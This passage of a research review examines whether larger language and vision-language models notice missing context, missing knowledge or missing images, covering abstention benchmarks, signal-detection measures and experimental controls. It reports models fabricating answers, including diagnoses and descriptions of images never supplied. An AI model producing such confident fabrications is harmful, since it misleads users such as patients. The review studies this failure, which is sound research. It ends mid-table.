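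These projections assume that both curves have the same spread, and a single pair of rates isn't enough to test that. An experimenter who runs several prompts gets several pairs and can check whether they fit one value of d′. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses this approach for refusals of unsafe requests and finds that prompts mainly change the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports something similar for models judging whether an AI wrote a text. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. The criterion therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so comparing two model sizes under one prompt can't establish that one is generally more willing to abstain.

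Very good models can have rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total. With no false abstentions in 100 inputs, F becomes 0.5/101 and z(F) is −2.58. With none in 1,000, z(F) is −3.29, so d′ goes up just because the test is longer. Experiments should therefore test models of different sizes on the same number of inputs.

Real models can differ in the way the invented ones do. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models on a test of whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had similar accuracy, 65% and 64%, averaged over examples that needed the tool and examples that didn't. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

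Dong and colleagues built a test in which the right answer changes but the knowledge needed stays the same. A humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, and an industrial dehumidifier does the reverse. Pairing each device with each room gives four questions. To answer them, a model has to know what the devices do and also take the state of the room into account. Across 44 open models, sensitivity, or how well a model tells the cases apart, generally rose with size within a family. In Qwen3, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion, which is a model's bias toward one answer. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, were biased in opposite directions.

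This is fairly good evidence that larger models discriminate better, although the test measures whether they can tell when an action is warranted, not when information is missing. Models with higher sensitivity on the humidifier test also tended to have a higher d′ on *QuestBench*, where Dong and colleagues asked models whether they already had enough information to answer.

Dong and colleagues found that some of the models' reluctance to use a tool was only a preference for the word "No". They tested this by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. Abstention tests that use yes-or-no questions need the same reversal.

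### Controls for prior knowledge

A high d′ shows that a model's abstentions track whether the input is sufficient, but not where its correct answers come from. A strong prior may still lead a model to answer when it should abstain. Experimenters can control for this in several ways, but none is enough alone.

The simplest way is to ask each question without the evidence and drop the ones the model gets right. This removes questions the model can answer from memory alone, but not those it can answer by combining memory with partial evidence. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered some questions correctly from insufficient documents after this filter. The filter also affects comparisons between model sizes. If a larger model can guess more answers, more of its questions are dropped, and the rest may be harder or stranger than the smaller model's. Dropping every question that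 any of the models can guess gives them all the same questions, but the remaining set is unusual.

A graded score discards less. Hao and Floresca used the Prior Harnessing Index, which starts with the log probability of the right answer given the question without an image. It then subtracts the log probability of the same answer when the question is only "What is the answer?" An analyst can compare models on items with similar scores. The index is uninformative about individual items when every item uses the same question, such as "Which diagnosis does this image show?"

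Another control uses items where the obvious guess is wrong, such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. A model that answers "eagle" almost certainly used the image. But if it answers "parrot" from a blurred picture, it may have noticed the blur and made the best guess available. A test made up only of such items also penalises a model for having an accurate prior, as in the invented example with dogs and cats.

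NaturalBench gives a fairer mix of cases by pairing each yes-or-no question with two photographs that have opposite answers, so a guess from the wording is right for one and wrong for the other. Three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 percentage points less accurate when the photograph contradicted the answer they gave without seeing it. Pairing can balance out such guesses without showing where they come from. Vankadaru and DuTell attribute the answers given without photographs mostly to a default "yes" or "no", not to knowledge about the objects.

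Asking each question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, shows what a model would have guessed. When MedGemma could abstain, it did so on all 256 black images that replaced photographs of retinas. When it had to choose, it gave the same diagnosis every time and was right on 25%, which is chance for that sample, so abstaining lost only lucky guesses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) calculates a sensitivity from forced choices among four answers to factual questions, so that a model's reluctance to answer cannot affect it. But that sensitivity concerns right and wrong answers, and a model could be excellent at choosing answers without recognising when a question has none.

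The way the option to abstain is presented also affects how often models choose it. MedGemma stopped abstaining on the black images when Hao and Floresca moved the option from last place to first or to the middle. In fog with a visibility of 7.8 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on 85% of questions when the option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on only 53% when it read "I don't know". SmolVLM2 chose the first wording on 96% of clean images. An experiment should therefore rotate the option's position, try more than one wording, and include open questions that don't mention missing information, since these are closest to ordinary use.

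Matching models on clean accuracy makes it less likely that a difference in abstention comes from one model failing at the task itself. The match can extend to damaged images. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures how much ability a model retains:

r = (accuracy on damaged images − chance) / (accuracy on clean images − chance)

On four-option questions, a model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 60% retains (60 − 25)/(95 − 25), or half, of its ability. For each model, the experimenter can choose the level of damage that brings r nearest to 0.5.

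Equal accuracy can still have different causes. On one collection of everyday photographs, models typically retained at least 56% of their ability when the longer side of the image was only 5 pixels. The paper does not establish whether they used crude visual cues or guessed from the question. Matching on r also gives a model with sharper vision more heavily damaged pictures, and that damage may be easier to notice. If larger models notice gaps partly because they see better, matching removes a real benefit of size. It is therefore best to report the comparison at both equal damage and equal r.

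As a final control, an experiment can check whether a model that reconstructs an answer says so. "The label is blurred, but these are probably 5 mg tablets" and "These are 5 mg tablets" are equally accurate if the guess is right, but only the first warns the reader. Multiple-choice tests can't capture this difference. A judge can sort open-ended answers by whether they are correct and whether they identify the damaged part. The judge should also do this for clean images, because some models add caveats to everything. A specific disclosure, such as naming the blurred line, is more convincing evidence of noticing than a general warning. However, there is no sharp boundary between reading and reconstruction. Most people can read "pr_dnisone" without feeling that they have guessed, and nobody would want a model to mention the missing letter.

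### An experiment that crosses size, severity and typicality

These controls could be combined in an experiment on four sizes of one model family, such as Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and repeated in a second family. The test would use 400 questions, each paired with two photographs that give different answers. For half of the questions, one photograph would show what people expect, such as a dog on a lead, and the other something unusual, such as a cat on a lead. The other half would be neutral questions, such as whether the lead is red or blue, where neither answer is much more likely in advance. Asking the questions without an image would check whether the models share these expectations.

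Each photograph would appear clean, at two levels of blur that experts can read, at one where they disagree, and at one where none of them can answer. A blank or unrelated image would replace it in the last condition. The experimenter would apply the blur at each model's input size, and only to the part of the picture that contains the answer. A second copy would have the same blur over an equal area elsewhere. This copy would still contain the answer, so it would help identify models that abstain whenever a picture looks bad. The models would answer every item as a forced choice, with an option to abstain, and in their own words. The main analysis would use all the items, and a separate analysis would use only those that models of every size answer correctly when the photograph is clean.

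At each level beyond the experts' limit, the analyst can estimate sensitivity and criterion together from

z(P(abstain)) = −c + d′x

where x is ½ for an insufficient image and −½ for its sufficient copy. Separate estimates for each size, and for neutral questions and questions with a strong expectation, would distinguish four hypotheses about larger models.

| Larger models... | Forced answers | Abstention |
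|---|---|---|
| notice gaps better | Need not change | Rises on insufficient images but not on sufficient copies, so d′ rises for both types of question |
| guess more persuasively | More accurate on expected answers and less accurate on unusual ones, especially in heavy blur | Falls on insufficient images where expectations are strong, but not on neutral questions |
| read damaged images better | More accurate on both expected and unusual answers at moderate blur | Begins at heavier blur, with little difference between sizes at equal r |
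| are only more willing to answer | Do not change | Falls on sufficient and insufficient images alike, so c rises and d′ does not |

Blank images provide a check on the analysis. Without the photograph, the expected and unusual versions of a question are identical, so any difference in abstention between them must be random or come from an error in the setup. The useful comparison with blank images is between questions that have a strongly expected answer and neutral ones.

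If each group has 200 sufficient and 200 insufficient images, and the models abstain at rates like those in the invented case, a gap in d′ of about 0.45 between two models would be roughly two standard errors. The experiment could therefore detect a difference as large as the one between 0.78 and 1.64. Testing whether that difference depends on expectations would take more images.

More than one hypothesis may be true. If d′ rises with size on neutral questions but stays flat where expectations are strong, larger models have become better at noticing gaps, but their priors keep them from noticing the gaps that are easiest to fill. Average abstention recall could then rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how many questions of each type the test includes.

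## Do larger language models notice when a question or its context lacks information?

Three studies of text questions seem to disagree, but they removed different kinds of information and measured different things. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size made almost no difference to how often Llama models abstained. Joren and colleagues found that large commercial models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the documents supplied with a question were insufficient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that larger reasoning models abstained more often on unanswerable mathematics problems. Only Kirichenko's and Liu's teams compared sizes within a model family.

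### Almost no effect of size in AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench combines 20 collections of questions, which Kirichenko and colleagues sort into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions, outdated answers, missing context and unclear intent.

The researchers made three of the mathematics and science collections themselves from standard tests. They picked problems in which a description comes before the final question, kept each original as the answerable version, and made an unanswerable copy by deleting everything before the question. In an invented example, "A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls and sells 50. How many rolls are left?" would become "How many rolls are left?" The missing information is very easy to notice, and a model that gives a number has made up the missing details as well as the answer.

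A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a model that abstained on 40% of questions would appear to abstain on about 42%, and one that abstained on 60% would appear to abstain on about 58%. A true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 15, so random mistakes could hide a small effect of size but not a large one. A bias would be harder to rule out, because the labelled responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the 88% doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on the smallest and largest Llama models.

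Average abstention recall across all the collections barely changed between Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Comparisons between different companies' models also suggested that size made little difference. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, and the commercial models o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were not far above Llama 8B. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

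A flat average can hide trends in opposite directions. On GSM8K-Abstain, a set of school math problems with their context deleted, models that solved more of the complete problems also abstained more on the incomplete ones, probably because both tasks require working out what the answer depends on. For example, a model that knows it needs the number of trays can notice when that number is missing.

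On FreshQA, a collection of questions about changing facts, the more accurate models abstained less. Kirichenko and colleagues count a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the models' latest training data. Suppose a company has just replaced its chief executive and a user asks who runs it. The question is complete, and nothing in it shows that the model's information is old. Knowing more facts could lower a model's abstention score here, because a model that learned the previous name has an answer to give, while one that never learned it has a reason to say it doesn't know.

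These correlations are across models from several families, so they don't establish that larger Llama models gained on one collection and lost on the other. They do show that the average mixes different abilities. The average also includes collections where size could make little difference, such as a set of famously unknown facts, where recall was nearly perfect, and MediQ, a set of medical cases, where it was nearly zero. The study is good evidence that size did not produce a general tendency to abstain, but weaker evidence about missing context in particular.

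### When memory can replace the missing context

Joren and colleagues compared how models answered questions when the accompanying documents contained enough information and when they didn't. When the information was insufficient, the large models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. However, models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training.

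Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, the smallest model in the main comparison, gave the most wrong answers on two of the three collections. Its accuracy was better on the third, HotpotQA, which Joren and colleagues attribute to shorter documents. Smaller models also often abstained or answered wrongly when the documents were sufficient. The result therefore doesn't show that a larger model is more likely to give a wrong answer when information is missing.

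An invented example shows how a larger model can abstain less and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each get 100 questions with insufficient documents:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Smaller model | 20 | 50 | 30 |

The smaller model has higher abstention recall (30% against 20%) but also gives more wrong answers. The larger model abstains on 20 of the 50 questions it fails to answer correctly (40%), and the smaller one on 30 of 80 (38%). Depending on the measure, a researcher could truthfully report that the larger model is less cautious, more reliable or about the same.

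Among the large models, Claude abstained more often than Gemini and GPT-4o when the documents were insufficient, and was right less often. All three abstained less when given documents than when given none. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, Claude's from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents often contained the answer, but Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context at all also makes models more confident.

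An older experiment shows more directly how memory affects abstention. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) asked six models questions with the original passage, no passage or an unrelated passage. The prompt told the models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. The table compares GPT-4o with Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller open model, on questions that the original passage answers.

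| Share of questions on which the model abstained | Right passage | No passage | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 (Wikipedia), Flan-T5-XL | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| SQuAD2 (Wikipedia), GPT-4o | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| QASPER (research papers), Flan-T5-XL | 13% | 78% | 68% |
| QASPER (research papers), GPT-4o | 41% | 98% | 94% |

On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-4o abstained far less than Flan-T5 when the passage was missing. It had probably learned many of the answers in training, and without a passage these were ordinary general-knowledge questions. When an unrelated passage replaced the right one, GPT-4o abstained every time. On questions about details in particular computer science papers, which a model is less likely to have memorized, GPT-4o abstained more than Flan-T5 in every condition, including the one where it should have answered.

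So whether GPT-4o seemed better or worse than the small model at noticing a missing passage depended on how much GPT-4o could recall. The form of the question also mattered. On one set of yes-or-no biomedical questions, none of the six models abstained when the passage was unrelated, and they tended to answer "no".

### False claims and stray words

An insufficient context usually contains irrelevant material, and sometimes a false statement. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly such text influences models of different sizes. It studied contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour a word simply because it has appeared in the context.

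The test gives a model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is", first alone and then after some other text. A model assigns each possible next word a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Entrainment is the change in the score of a word from the added text:

Δ = logit(word | added text) − logit(word | no added text)

Across seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, the average change followed a power law, E(N) = aNᵇ, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means larger models respond less to the added text.

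| Added text | Example | b |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant true statement | "The water is warm." | +0.09 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | +0.22 |

Doubling a model's size reduced the boost from a false claim by about 20% and increased the boost from a random word by about 16%. Over the whole range of sizes, the boost from a false claim fell from 9.69 to 2.30, and the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. All four trends had the same signs in a second model family, Pythia. Kukreja and colleagues propose that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the context and at rejecting statements that conflict with what they know. A random word contradicts nothing, so only the improvement in copying affects its boost.

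The increase for random words would rarely change the model's answer. A random word multiplied the odds of the wrong word, relative to the right answer, by about 2 in the smallest model and about 9 in the largest, but a word like "calculator" starts with tiny odds of being given as the capital of Germany. Even in the largest model, a false claim boosted its word more than a random word did.

These models date from 2023 and were not trained as chatbots, and the test did not let them abstain. The study therefore shows how the models' size affects the weight they give to unhelpful text, but not whether they would recognise it as unhelpful. The improvement on false claims also seems to depend on knowing the truth, so it may not extend to details that only the user knows.

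### Unanswerable mathematics

Mathematics problems with missing conditions make a cleaner test, because a model usually can't fill in the missing number from memory. Liu and colleagues used two collections, SUM and UMWP. SUM takes competition problems and makes them unanswerable by deleting key information or making it vague, adding impossible conditions, introducing unrelated objects or removing the question itself. UMWP, which is also part of AbstentionBench, contains easier word problems.

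The R1-Distill-Qwen models in the table are Qwen models with further training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Model | Abstained, SUM | Abstained, UMWP | Right on answerable problems, SUM | Right on answerable problems, UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 48% | 70% | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 80% | 61% | 94% |
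| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 82% | 67% | 94% |

In both families the larger model abstained more without losing accuracy on answerable problems, so it probably wasn't just abstaining more on everything. Abstention rose by 16 and 7 points in the two families on the competition problems, but by only about 2 points on the word problems. On the collection that both studies used, Liu and colleagues therefore found an effect of size not much larger than the average effect Kirichenko and colleagues found.

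Some of the gain on SUM may come from finishing within the limit of 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per response. Larger models were less often still repeating themselves at the limit, which counted as a failure to abstain. Model family mattered more than size. Qwen3-8B abstained more often than the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on both collections, by 10 and 30 points.

The prompt forbade extra assumptions and told the model to answer "I don't know" if the problem lacked information, which made abstention easier than it would be in ordinary use. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), Qwen3 models without such a prompt solved about nine in ten answerable problems but made up answers to more than half of the unanswerable ones. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), all seven reasoning models tested were worse at abstaining on unanswerable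 questions than at solving answerable ones.

The widest comparison within one model family uses much harder problems. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected research-level problems from mathematicians and kept 99 that had failed quality control because they were contradictory, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. A model gets credit only for explaining that the problem is flawed, so a bare refusal counts as wrong. The table gives the share of these problems on which standard Qwen3 models succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

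| Qwen3 size | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved a sound problem | 3% | 6% | 9% | 12% | 15% |
| Diagnosed a flawed problem | 11% | 5% | 5% | 21% | 28% |

Problem-solving scores rose steadily with model size. Diagnosis scores fell from 11% to 5%, stayed flat, and then rose sharply from 14 billion parameters, reaching 28%. The test had 99 problems, so the fall amounts to six problems and the rise to 23, which makes the rise harder to attribute to chance.

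The trend reversed in a later series of Qwen3 models tuned for longer reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model diagnosed 24% of the flawed problems, the 30-billion model 21%, and the 235-billion model only 5%. A limit on output length may have held the largest model back, but with five times as many tokens it still diagnosed only 9%, while its score on sound problems rose from 15% to 22%.

Larger commercial models solved far more of the hard problems than their smaller siblings and diagnosed flaws about equally well. Averaged over three attempts, the results were:

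| | Sound problems solved | Flawed problems diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 26% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 28% |

The open model GLM-5 had the best diagnosis score, 49%, but solved only 10% of the sound problems. This suggests that the ability to solve problems this hard is a poor predictor of the ability to spot flaws in them. However, the flaws are often subtle, and finding one may require a proof, so a model that fails here could still notice a simpler omission, such as the dog's weight. The scores also don't show how often each model would call a sound problem flawed.

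### A larger model that abstains more often

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) measured abstention by two sizes of Qwen 3.5 on the same 300 claims, with and without the relevant evidence. One version of each claim came with evidence gathered by human annotators, mixed with passages about other claims, while the other came only with passages about other claims. The model could call the claim supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence, or reply that there was not enough information.

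With the evidence withheld, the model with 27 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 21 claims, compared with 43 for the one with 9 billion. By abstention recall alone, the larger model was better at noticing that the evidence was missing. But it also abstained much more when the evidence was there. The annotators had reached a verdict on 255 of the claims, and on these the larger model abstained 113 times and the smaller one 60 times. In terms of signal detection theory, with d′ for sensitivity and c for reluctance to abstain, the results are:

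| | Abstained without the evidence | Abstained with the evidence | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86% | 24% | 1.79 | −0.17 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 93% | 44% | 1.62 | −0.67 |

Both models distinguished fairly well between having the evidence and lacking it. The larger model was no better at this, and the small difference in d′ is within sampling error. But the larger model had a lower threshold for abstaining, so it abstained more often whether or not it had the evidence.

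In one case, the claim said that two named men had received eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The smaller model called the claim supported and treated the missing names as a minor gap. The larger model answered that there was not enough information. This counted as a mistake because the annotators had accepted the evidence, although the instructions required evidence for the whole claim. Some of the larger model's "false" abstentions may therefore reflect a stricter but defensible standard for sufficient evidence.

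Some of the verdicts the models gave without evidence were also defensible. The annotators had reached the same verdict in 27 of the smaller model's 43 cases and 17 of the larger model's 21. The models may have known the answers, or the passages about other claims may have helped.

The 27-billion-parameter model's greater reluctance may not be a general effect of size. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt on the smaller model and ran both models in compressed form with reasoning switched off. Of two similarly sized models from other families, Gemma 4 31B gave a verdict on 159 of the 300 claims with the evidence present, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B on 79.

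Recent commercial models differ even more in their willingness to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. When the right answer was available, abstention rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63% for the model listed as ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 points, and the increase was statistically reliable for just two models. Astra would score much higher than Terra on abstention recall, even though most of its abstentions did not depend on whether the right answer was available.

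The test removes the correct answer but leaves the question intact, so a model that knows the subject could notice that none of the options is right. Noticing that a question lacks context is a different skill. Still, the result shows that current models can differ widely in how often they abstain and respond only weakly to the removal of the correct answer, which should affect whether they abstain.

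### Missing knowledge is a different problem

Some of the best-known evidence on model size concerns complete questions whose answers a model may not know. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict the probability that they would know an answer. This probability rose when the prompt included relevant source material, so it depended partly on what the input contained. But the models were not predicting whether the input was sufficient.

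Two years later, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). In the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave plausible wrong answers. The questions, which included additions, anagrams and geography, were complete, so avoiding them was a sign of limited ability, not of missing information. Size and later training also changed together in many of the comparisons.

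These two findings are compatible, because a model could assign well-calibrated probabilities to answers and still answer every question. Kadavath and colleagues measured those probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues measured how models responded to questions.

A current test of missing knowledge shows both trends. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 6,000 difficult factual questions without documents or tools, and told models to answer only if they were confident. With c correct, p partly correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main measures are

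net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get fully right. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. The smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered about 22% wrongly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Artificial Analysis, the company that made the benchmark, found that accuracy correlated strongly with model size but the hallucination rate did not.

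Models have since improved a great deal. The best net score at launch was 4.8. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Leading models can therefore combine wide knowledge with few wrong guesses, which was rare a year earlier.

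A model can have a low hallucination rate without being able to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. A model that abstains on every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark launched.

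*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) provides direct evidence that missing knowledge and unanswerable questions need separate tests. The study distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from questions that nobody should answer as asked. A signal of doubt about an answer did not reliably identify the unanswerable questions, which needed a different signal. This result held in five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, including three sizes of Qwen2.5, and on real users' questions with false premises.

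### The findings by type of gap

The table sorts the findings by what was missing. "Mixed" marks comparisons between different families.

| What was missing | Study | Measure | Sizes | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions in school and competition mathematics | Liu and colleagues | Abstention recall, with an invitation to abstain | 7B to 14B; 8B to 14B | Up 7 to 16 points on hard problems, about 2 on easy ones |
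| A sound statement of a research problem | Son and colleagues | Flaw diagnosed in one of three attempts | 0.6B to 32B; 4B to 235B | Up unevenly in one series, down in the other |
| Evidence for a claim | Pavlíček and colleagues | Abstention with and without the evidence | 9B and 27B | More abstention in both cases, d′ about the same |
| Several kinds of information | Kirichenko and colleagues | Mean abstention recall | 8B to 405B | Almost no change |
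| The answer in retrieved documents | Joren and colleagues | Right, wrong or abstained | Mixed | The smallest model gave the most wrong answers on two of three collections |
| The passage a question is about | Wen and colleagues | Abstention rate | Mixed | Less abstention than a small model where memory could help, more where it couldn't |
| Relevant text, with false or stray text in its place | Kukreja and colleagues | Change in a word's score | 0.1B to 13B | Less pull from false claims, more from stray words |
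| The model's own knowledge | Kadavath and colleagues | Calibration | Up to 52B | Better |
| The model's own knowledge or skill | Zhou and colleagues | Avoidance of complete questions | Several families, with later training also varying | Less avoidance, more wrong answers |
| The model's own knowledge | Jackson and colleagues | Accuracy and hallucination rate | Mixed | More accurate, no clear change in hallucination rate |

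The three findings at the start of the section are largely compatible. Larger models noticed more missing conditions in hard mathematics problems, where memory helps little and finding the gap takes some of the same skill as solving the problem. The gain was small on easier problems, and an average over many kinds of question could easily hide it. The wrong answers Joren and colleagues observed in large models show that those models are far from reliable, but a smaller model did no better.

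On flawed research problems, however, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters did worse than the one with 4 billion. That would be surprising if the ability to notice a gap came with the ability to solve problems. The way developers train a model can evidently outweigh a very large difference in size.

The evidence is thinnest for false premises. AbstentionBench includes several datasets of questions with false premises, and the reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on two of them, but the models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The results on contextual entrainment suggest that larger models should be better at rejecting premises that contradict what they learned in training. Testing this would require asking models of several sizes from one current family the same questions with true and false premises, and counting how often each model objects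 to the true ones.

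## Do larger vision-language models notice when the image is missing, blank or wrong?

Leading models of 2025 regularly described pictures that nobody had sent them, even though a missing image ought to be easier to notice than a missing condition in a mathematics problem. A model needs no knowledge of the subject to tell whether the input includes a picture.

### Questions sent without an image

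*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for answering as if an image were present when none was given. The researchers measured this with Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to a picture ("What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?"), but the researchers attached no picture and gave no other instructions. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

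The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both gave supporting anatomical detail.

The rate depended heavily on the prompt. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in such tests, raised most of the rates to between 90% and 100%. Models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces for developers, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Missing the problem is somewhat more excusable in that case, because the line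 is false. But software could easily produce this input if an upload failed after the line was written.

Asadi and colleagues used the same line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent results, but the model named diseases more often in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

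The study shows that a newer version of a model can have a higher mirage rate than an older one, so updating a model did not reliably fix the problem. The study doesn't compare models of known sizes.

### Accuracy that survives removal of the image

A model can also do well on vision tests without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four commercial models on six standard tests with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The second figure in each cell below comes from the counts of correct answers without images, which Asadi and colleagues published for three of the models and three of the tests.

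| Accuracy with → without images | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62% → 44% | 66% → 44% | 76% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% → 45% | 66% → 49% | 68% → 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% → 32% | 78% → 38% | 81% → 45% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model with images and the least accurate without them on all three tests. Random choice among five options would give 20% accuracy. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept a little over half of its accuracy above that level on the first two tests, while Gemini 3 Pro kept only 25% and 31%. The paper claims that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them, but the gain was larger for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests. The claim and these figures may come from different runs.

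These tests required models to give exactly one answer, so the scores show how guessable the questions are and provide little evidence of whether a model noticed that anything was missing. Guessing well doesn't require a large model. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

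The researchers then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15%, below chance. The filter itself caused part of that drop. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter removes many questions that can't be reliably guessed without the image. It also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures of vision.

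You can't tell from a model's reasoning whether it had an image. Without one, the models often described a picture that would support their chosen answer, and didn't mention the clues in the question's wording that may have led them to it. We would expect this if a model fills in a likely image, as Ahmed and colleagues suppose, and then reasons about it as usual. The evidence comes from examples rather than a blind comparison. A more dependable check is to remove the image and see whether the description changes.

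### Four versions of each question

Phantom-0 contains no questions with their images attached, so a model that always denied seeing anything would get a perfect score. It also has no questions with the wrong image attached. The test by Ahmed and colleagues includes both cases. The model answers 1,000 questions from ten domains, each one four times, with the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. A question about one patient's X-ray might come with another patient's X-ray, or with a scanned invoice.

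Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.5, the question, the response and a caption of the image the model had received, because the response alone doesn't show whether a description fits the image. A response to a blank or wrong image counts as a mirage unless it acknowledges the problem or, for a wrong image, describes what that image shows. Replacing the captions with the images left 98% of the verdicts unchanged.

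Human annotators agreed with the judge less often. The judge flagged 96% of the responses they called mirages, but they confirmed only 60% of the responses it flagged. The true rates are therefore probably lower than those in this table, which covers the ten released models in the main comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Mirages on blank or wrong images | Correct with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
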